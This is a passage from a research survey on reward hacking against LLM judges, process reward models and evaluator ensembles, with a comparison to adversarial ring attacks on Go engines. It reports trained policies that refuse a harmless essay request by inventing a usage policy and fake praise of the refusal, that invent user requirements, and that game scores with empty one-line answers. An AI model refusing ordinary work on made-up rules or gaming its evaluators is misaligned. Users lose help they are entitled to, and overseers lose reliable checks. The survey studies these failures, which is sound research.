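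### Training against judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues from Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning judges remain reliable when they supply the reward. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model as the gold standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, set to its highest reasoning effort. It scored chatbot answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 scored examples to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

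The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning along with its score, a method known as *distillation*. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the largest possible error. This second stage mainly taught the judges to stop producing unusable output, which fell from 5–10% of cases to under 1%.

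Liu and colleagues then froze the judges and trained three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, against them for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

With non-reasoning judges, the results looked like those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold score rose for a time and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but every policy eventually exploited its judge. The team tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented this.

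With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores went up. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The answers were terrible, although anyone looking only at the curves would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

### Refusing the request and praising the refusal

In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy refuses, claiming that the platform's rules forbid this kind of writing. It makes up a usage policy to match and adds what looks like an independent assessment praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave this answer 9 out of 9. The policy used the same strategy consistently in the 100 answers the team inspected by hand.

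Earlier trials had produced manipulative answers, so the judge already had instructions to look for them and rate them as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the strategy still deceived gpt-oss-120b.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why thinking for longer didn't help. The judge assumes almost immediately that a policy forbids the essay, and never checks whether that policy exists. It then reasons sensibly from that assumption that a forbidden request should be refused, and that this refusal is a good one because it gives a reason and offers alternatives.

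The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and maths problems. The policies built on Qwen models didn't match it on this benchmark, so its success depended partly on the starting model.

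Another Llama policy had no such trouble with hard prompts. Its 8-billion-parameter judge reasoned about two answers side by side and chose the better one. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about the same as o3. It learned to add requirements that the user had never stated, which its own answer met and the competing answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. On the hard prompts, the policy fooled GPT-4.1 even though GPT-4.1 had instructions to write its own answer before comparing the other two.

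GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that other judges lack. However, Zhou found that errors learned against one judge also fooled judges from other model families. Both models were released in 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool in this way.

Self-praise can do harm that a benchmark does not detect. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter policy a bonus for praising its own answers. After training on instruction-following tasks, it scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. Yet on Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

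### How far the parallel with Go goes

These results resemble the attack on KataGo. A weaker system defeated a much more capable evaluator with a trick that a person would see through immediately, and it needed a lot of practice to do so. Each full training run involved more than a million graded answers, and the gold score rose sharply only late in the run. Similarly, the cyclic attack became reliable against search only late in the attacker's training.

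Extra computation also failed to help KataGo and gpt-oss-120b because it built on their initial errors without checking them. KataGo's search averages value estimates that can all share the same error, and gpt-oss-120b built a chain of reasonable steps on a false premise.

The language-model result is more worrying than the Go result because these policies never received a reward from gpt-oss-120b. They trained against a much smaller judge trained to imitate it, whereas the Go attacker trained against KataGo itself. Keeping a strong evaluator out of the training loop therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain a reliable check.

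The parallel with KataGo is weaker in other ways. Nobody has shown that gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1 grades better than people, and on these answers they graded far worse. So the experiment doesn't show that a superhuman judge would be exploitable. The mistake may also be easier to fix than KataGo's trouble with rings, since a separate check for unnecessary refusals would probably catch most of these answers. But a hand-written rule stopped the first attack on KataGo, and further training then found the cyclic attack. The policy that invented user requirements suggests that the same could happen here.

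### Why agreement on a test set was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table compares each judge's agreement with what happened to the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold score by the end of training |
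|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Very high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | Very high |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Low |

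Policies trained with the judge that had the best agreement eventually got poor scores from the gold standard. The 4-billion-parameter judge with distilled reasoning ranked near the bottom for agreement, but policies trained with it got excellent gold scores. This is probably because the answers used to test agreement came from ordinary models, which rarely invent usage policies.

The table also shows which design choices made a difference:

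- **Rubrics.** The gold standard wrote a list of criteria for each request. These raised the non-reasoning judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but didn't stop policies from exploiting it.
- **Reasoning effort.** The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens (word fragments) before scoring. More reasoning led to higher gold scores.
- **Distillation.** Reasoning helped only when the judge had learned it from the gold standard. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone were exploited much like the non-reasoning ones.

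Liu and colleagues take the last result to mean that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may be critical. Another, less encouraging explanation is that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, probably picks up its flaws, so answers that exploit the judge also get high scores from the gold standard. A judge trained only on the scores has flaws of its own, and the gold standard can give low scores to answers that exploit them. If so, the gold score partly measured how similar the two judges were rather than how good the policies were.

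Raychev and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. In their story-writing experiments, verdict-only judges produced better policies than reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. But their reasoning judges were not trained by distillation, and their gold standard was itself a verdict-only model. In both studies, the policies with the highest gold scores were trained with the judges built most like the gold standard. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may explain their result. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance.

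Reasoning may still bring some benefit. When judges had only 1.7 billion parameters, policies trained against either kind eventually got worse, but those trained against the reasoning judge peaked higher and declined less. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a policy did 7% better on Arena-Hard's creative writing when its judge had been rewarded for sound reasoning as well as correct verdicts. However, Liu and colleagues' policies excelled on this same benchmark by deception, so the score alone can't show that the writing improved.

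Writing out its reasoning can also make a judge easier for a policy to fool. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied judges that compare maths answers with a reference answer. They tried 13 kinds of junk answer, including stray symbols and gibberish, and found that judges that write out their reasoning were much easier to fool than xVerify, a family of judges that give the verdict directly. They attribute this to the reasoning, which junk text can steer before the judge reaches a verdict. Size helped, but not reliably. A general Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the junk answers on average, while the maths-specialized version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

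Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small reasoning judge, which raised the share of correct answers it recognized on a difficult test from 49% to 62%. After about 450 steps of training against this judge, the policy's reward jumped while its grades from GPT-4o fell steeply. The original judge, which had done worse on the test, showed no such failure. Lyu and colleagues later retested this pair. When xVerify supplied the reward instead, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. xVerify's directness may not fully explain this, since it was also trained specifically to tell right answers from wrong ones.

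### Scoring each step of the policy's reasoning

Process reward models examine the policy's reasoning instead of making the judge reason. This should make mistakes harder to hide, but in work by Tiwari and colleagues, policies got near-perfect scores while solving almost no problems. The two reward models in that work failed in quite different ways.

The first, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and it fell to 0.472 after rewording. The researchers attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but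 this doesn't mean that the mathematics was right.

The second, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, looks for errors and gives a solution the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the policy was answering every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This earned a perfect score, presumably because the sentence contained no mathematics that could be wrong.

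Ordinary tests were misleading about both weaknesses. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions, the scores usually changed by less than 0.1, which suggested that style hardly mattered. They also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems, but the same method failed against the Qwen model. This made the Qwen model look more robust, yet the policy exploited it faster and more completely. Deleting the question was a simpler and more revealing test. It lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, so the score evidently depended very little on the problem.

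The same gap affects ordinary reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that a reward model's accuracy on its benchmark predicts performance in best-of-n selection well, but warns that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish ranked first on that benchmark, yet it scored all 800 meaningless answers from their more successful attack above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

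Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing an evaluator by training a policy against it before relying on it. This test would have exposed both of their reward models, because competition maths problems have known answers. For essays and stories, the test needs some other trustworthy measure. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges would have passed the test if gpt-oss-120b had been used as that measure.

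## Exploits that carry over between independently trained evaluators

Checking one evaluator with another is useful only if the two make different mistakes. The policies that learned to invent usage rules also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train them, so a second evaluator can miss the answers it is supposed to catch.

An exploit can carry over in two ways. In *direct transfer*, an attack developed against one evaluator works unchanged on another. In other cases, the evaluators have a *shared weakness*, but the attack must be adapted to work on both. Direct transfer is the main danger when developers train a policy against one evaluator and use another only to check the results. A shared weakness matters more if they later train against the second evaluator too, because training will then adapt the attack.

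### Ring attacks on other Go engines

Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic attacker only against KataGo, then had it play two other superhuman engines. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97% against KataGo. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it kept predicting moves that the other engines didn't play.

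Even these low win rates are evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to KataGo, because a player this bad shouldn't win at all. A 3.5% win rate normally means that a player is about 580 rating points below the opponent. Even if ELF OpenGo were only as strong as the best human, that would put the attacker at around 3,270, a professional's rating, yet a novice can beat the attacker. A novice is probably more than 2,000 points below such an engine, and even with a 2,000-point gap the weaker player would win only about one game in 100,000. The attacker must therefore have found a flaw, and it won these games by capturing rings, as it did against KataGo.

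People can adapt the attack more easily than a program tied to its model of KataGo can. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

| Engine | Unchanged attacker | People using the ring attack |
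|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Won 6.1% | Pelrine won against 100,000 visits per move, and others have won too |
| ELF OpenGo | Won 3.5% | People have won |
| Sai | No result reported | People have won |
| FineArt | No result reported | People have won |
| Golaxy | No result reported | Named as vulnerable in later work, without a win rate |

Wang and colleagues describe the human wins as consistent, but they give a win rate only for the KataGo bot. The results for the other engines therefore show that the weakness exists, but not how reliably a person can exploit it.

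An attack can fail to transfer directly even between closely related networks, so a failed transfer is poor evidence that an evaluator is safe. The cyclic attacker worked well against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Keeping an engine closed, like FineArt or Golaxy, also doesn't prevent people from developing an attack on a public engine and trying it on the closed one.

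### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai all use convolutional networks, and FineArt and Golaxy probably do too. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so a network needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. This seemed a natural explanation for the engines' trouble with large rings, and it fits David Wu's suggestion that KataGo counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone.

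*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an engine built around a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can draw on information from every other point within a single layer. The engine learned only from its own games, and its training recipe was otherwise similar to KataGo's.

The new engine was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation. The project's page, *Vision transformer*, rates it at 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, about the level of the best professionals. With twice as many visits, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after mishandling a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier engines. KataGo's training included hand-made positions to fix that problem, but the new engine's did not. Self-play had apparently given a different kind of network a second weakness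 already seen in earlier engines.

The original cyclic attacker, unchanged, won 2.5% of games against the new engine at 512 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary, describes the engine as professional but not superhuman at such low settings. After further training against the new engine, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine at that setting. The engine misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11, so distance across the board is a less likely explanation for the error.

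The experiment is better evidence that the engines share a weakness than that exploiting it takes little compute. Adapting the attacker took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the 563 used to train the new engine. The original attack on KataGo used only 14% of KataGo's training compute, although much of this difference is because the new engine trained so briefly.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability to cyclic attacks, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. The choice of network may still affect how severe it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Using 24 recorded games by the cyclic attacker, it reports an "attack probability" of 70%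 for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one.

KataGo has adopted transformers, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but that doesn't show whether they can handle ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Convolutional networks are apparently not the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they leave open that the problem lies in deep learning more generally. An engine that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If its value head wrongly rates rings as safe, neither side will attack them much, so rings will rarely die in the training games and the value head will get few examples that would correct the error. Two engines trained separately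 could end up with the same error this way.

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The results of Ju and colleagues count slightly against it. They trained both of their 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one handled rings badly even though its training included no self-play. Rings may be rare in all ordinary Go, whether people or programs play it. The networks were small, though, so they may have failed for lack of general skill.

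A good test would keep the network and the training budget the same and change only the opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest two methods. Policy-space response oracles keep a growing collection of strategies and repeatedly train a new one to beat a mixture of the old ones. The method used to train DeepNash to play the board game Stratego looks for an approximate equilibrium instead of just a strategy that beats the current one. If an engine trained in one of these ways resisted newly trained ring attackers much better, self-play would probably be the cause of the weakness. Such methods can need much more computation than self-play, so a fair comparison at KataGo's level would take a lot of computing power.

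### Language models that make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies might have different weaknesses, because developers train language models with different data and methods rather than through self-play on a single game. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

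On the smaller leaderboard, the models agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed more often. On the smaller leaderboard, the fitted model predicts 13.5 points more agreement if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points more if they come from the same company.

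Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This is a very simple kind of judge, but it makes the effect of shared errors easy to calculate. The judge overstates a model's accuracy by

P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a model gets 40 wrong, including 15 of the judge's 20. If the judge and the model choose the same wrong answer on 5 of those 15, the judge gives the model 60%, its true score. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9, the judge gives it 64%. The judges in the experiment generally overrated models less accurate than they were, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed. Using such scores as a reward would encourage a policy to copy the judge's mistakes.

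Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related bias in judges that read written answers. They measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. A similarity of zero therefore means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict. The observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so it also captures near misses.

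Nine judges then graded 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, the correlation between resemblance and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

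Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Recent judges also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In a wider comparison of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

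Part of this trend may come from wrong reference labels in the tests. When a label is wrong, good models will all choose the correct answer and appear to share an error. Suppose that three judges make independent errors on 3% of pairs and that 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, although their real errors are independent. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the measured ones. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation for their weaker open judges, but weaker judges make so many errors of their own that wrong labels matter less. Kim and colleagues mention the related problem that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract better models.

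Judges that share ordinary errors may not share exploits. None of these experiments trained a policy against a judge, and even closely related judges can respond very differently to unusual answers. Two large Qwen models tested by Huang and colleagues, for example, differed this way on junk text. Zhou provides more direct evidence of transfer, finding that errors learned against one judge also fooled judges from other families.

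### Which shared causes have evidence behind them

Common ancestry is the best-supported explanation for shared errors. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points to two models' agreement on errors, and sharing a developer added 6.6. A Llama model that handles images agreed with a text-only Llama model on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which makes sense if developers built one from the other. However, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9%.

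Distillation can probably pass on exploitable flaws. This would explain why policies that exploited Liu and colleagues' distilled judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b, the model those judges had learned to imitate. The idea that distillation explains the similarity between different companies' models is still conjecture. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to reduce the effect of distillation, but a developer may also train on a competitor's outputs.

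Shared training data is an obvious possible reason that exploits carry over, since developers use much of the same public text. None of these studies isolated its effect, which would require training otherwise identical models on different data and comparing their errors.

The evidence on training methods is thin and mixed. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with GRPO, and the average correlation between the models' errors as judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training used only about 200 examples and 100 steps, far fewer than a company would use. Goel and colleagues also looked at models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and suggest that changing the architecture may not help much either.

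The grading task itself may cause some errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judge make correlated errors. It lists overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions, shared training, and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, and concludes that its data can't separate them.

Even where ancestry matters, choosing a judge from another family may help little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) paired 15 open models and used simple classifiers on their internal activations to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How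 often two judges accept the same false claim depends on each judge's error rate as well as their similarity, so a more accurate judge from the same family can be a better check than a less accurate one from another family.

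## What an ensemble of evaluators removes and what it leaves

Judges that share many errors don't share all of them, so a group of judges may be harder to fool than any one member. Such a group is called an *ensemble*, or a panel when its members are LLM judges. Combining the members' scores removes much of the error that differs between them but can't remove a *shared error*, which every member makes on the same answer. A policy in training may learn to write answers that produce shared errors.

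### Ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance

The variance measures how widely the members' scores for that answer are spread, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median.

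To compare the rules, suppose five reward models each give a decent answer 0.5. One model overrates a bad answer, which gets scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. All five overrate a second bad answer and give it 3.

| Rule | Decent answer | Bad answer that fools one model | Bad answer that fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
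| Mean − 0.5 · variance | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 |

The mean ranks the first bad answer above the decent one, because one absurdly high score outweighs four sensible ones. The other rules avoid this mistake, but no rule helps when all five models are wrong about the same answer. A cautious rule such as the minimum can also underrate a good answer because one model scored it unfairly low.

Rules such as taking the minimum or median score make sense only if the ensemble's members use the same scale. Reward models learn from differences between scores, so a model's scores for all answers to a prompt can be shifted by the same arbitrary constant. That is harmless for a single model, but it makes the minimum and median across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore changed the training so that the scores of the two answers in each pair add up to roughly zero.

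### How much error averaging removes

Suppose that each of J judges gives a score equal to the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², counting each pair of judges in both orders. Dividing the sum by J to get the average divides its variance by J²:

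variance of the average error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging ten judges cuts the error variance to a tenth if their errors are uncorrelated, but doesn't reduce it at all if their errors are identical. In between, adding judges lowers the variance, but never below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single judge's error and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors.

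The *effective number of judges* is the number of judges with unrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

However large the panel, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine LLM judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Five judges supplied almost 2, and adding more similar judges would never raise the total above about 2.6.

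Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its best member. The table's last column comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates but errs independently of the others.

| Test | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Better of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
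| Better of two chatbot answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, since nobody can tell which judge is best without an answer key. A panel may still do better than a judge picked blindly. People also disagree on many items in the sentence tests, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But this disagreement can't explain most of the effect, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on the chatbot answers.

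Newer models give similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 judges, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of sentence and explanation tests. By the same formula, the 32 judges together had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

### How search finds the error that remains

These figures describe answers that nobody selected for their panel scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) considers best-of-n selection, which picks whichever of K answers has the highest average score from the panel.

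The panel can't overstate the chosen answer's quality by more than the largest of the K average errors. Suppose that these errors have variance v and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve. For any positive t, the expected value of the largest error is then at most

(log K)/t + tv/2

The value of t that makes this smallest gives the bound √(2v log K), with a natural logarithm. For σ = 1, ρ = 0.4 and K = 1,000, it works out as follows:

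| Judges | Variance of the average error (v) | Most the panel overstates quality, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| Infinitely many | 0.4 | 2.35 |

Four extra judges lower the bound by about 1.0, and all the judges after that lower it by only another 0.3.

The bound depends on v multiplied by log K, so a panel, by lowering v, allows a larger search for the same bound. With five judges, the search can reach about 590,000 answers before the bound returns to the single judge's 3.7, and with infinitely many it can reach about 32 million. That is ample for best-of-n, where few people draw more than a few thousand answers. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because it can search much further.

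The formula gives an upper limit, not a forecast, and it relies on the errors staying well behaved during the search. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a policy keeps changing in response to the panel's scores.

They also tried six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. The mean score chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the best single model for 7.5%, and the minimum score and the disagreement penalty for 10.8% each. None of these differed reliably from the mean. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 36.7%. The five-model panels beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. But the answers came from a tiny model that was right only 3% of the time, so this is weak evidence about panels that grade strong policies.

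### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

It would be useful to measure a panel's shared error from its scores alone, but Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. The proof is short. Judge j's score for an answer is

score = q + e_j

where q is the true quality and e_j is the judge's error. Now take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer. Add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

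score = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

Scores alone can't show how much of a rating reflects quality and how much reflects an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives confident answers two extra points. Those answers may really be two points better, or every judge may overrate them by two points. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, as does any other split of the two points between quality and error. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help decide between them.

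Disagreement measures something else. If the judges differ only in their errors, the expected variance among their scores for an answer is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly σ². Averaging therefore removes the part of each judge's error variance that shows up as disagreement and leaves the rest.

This can make a bad panel look reassuring. For example, suppose two panels each have five judges, all with σ² = 1. If the first panel's errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement is only 0.08, but the average has an error variance of 0.92. If the second panel's errors are uncorrelated, the disagreement is 0.8 and the average has an error variance of 0.2.

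Measuring shared error requires information from outside the panel, such as an answer key or a human check. If a stronger judge is used instead, its own mistakes distort the measurement. Whenever it rates an answer too low, every member of the panel seems to rate that answer too high, so the judge's error looks like one the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the panel with two outside measures solves this if the two have unrelated errors. Such measures are hard to find outside mathematics. When Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as the outside measures, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

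### Training against ensembles of reward models

The first experiments on language models looked promising. Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained five small reward models on the same set of its preferences, varying only the *fine-tuning seed*, the random number that sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

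With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score never declined under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules gave much higher gold scores than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

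Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement among ensemble members during training with noisy labels. It grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean score, but to only about 1.2 times with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently exploiting individual members, and disagreement is a good signal of that kind of exploit.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also varied the *pretraining seed*, which determines a language model's initial weights and the sample of text it first learns from. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task.

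The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries and scored it 2.2 points above a random one. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and only 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining. Models that share pretraining evidently also share some errors.

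This carried over to the ensembles. When a single reward model selected the summary, a larger reward model rated it higher than the starting policy's summary in 85.3% of cases. That rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% with five that had different pretraining seeds. Averaging the models' scores usually worked as well as any other rule for combining them, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

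In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds again did best, but they did not always prevent a decline. When Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models, the policy's score from the larger reward model fell in both cases. It fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with training against a single model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with training against the more diverse ensemble. A separate language model that had never seen the preference data found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, so the main results may be too favourable.

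Some exploits worked on every model in the ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful learned to write lists in about half of their answers, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Policies trained to summarize wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the original. A policy trained for factual accuracy instead wrote short summaries that left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to where ensemble members disagree, which tends to be on borderline cases that resemble their training data. On answers far from that data, the members may all extend the same pattern, such as "longer is better", and agree on a wrong judgment. Optimization moves the policy towards these unfamiliar answers, so a penalty for disagreement can fail on the answers where it is most needed.

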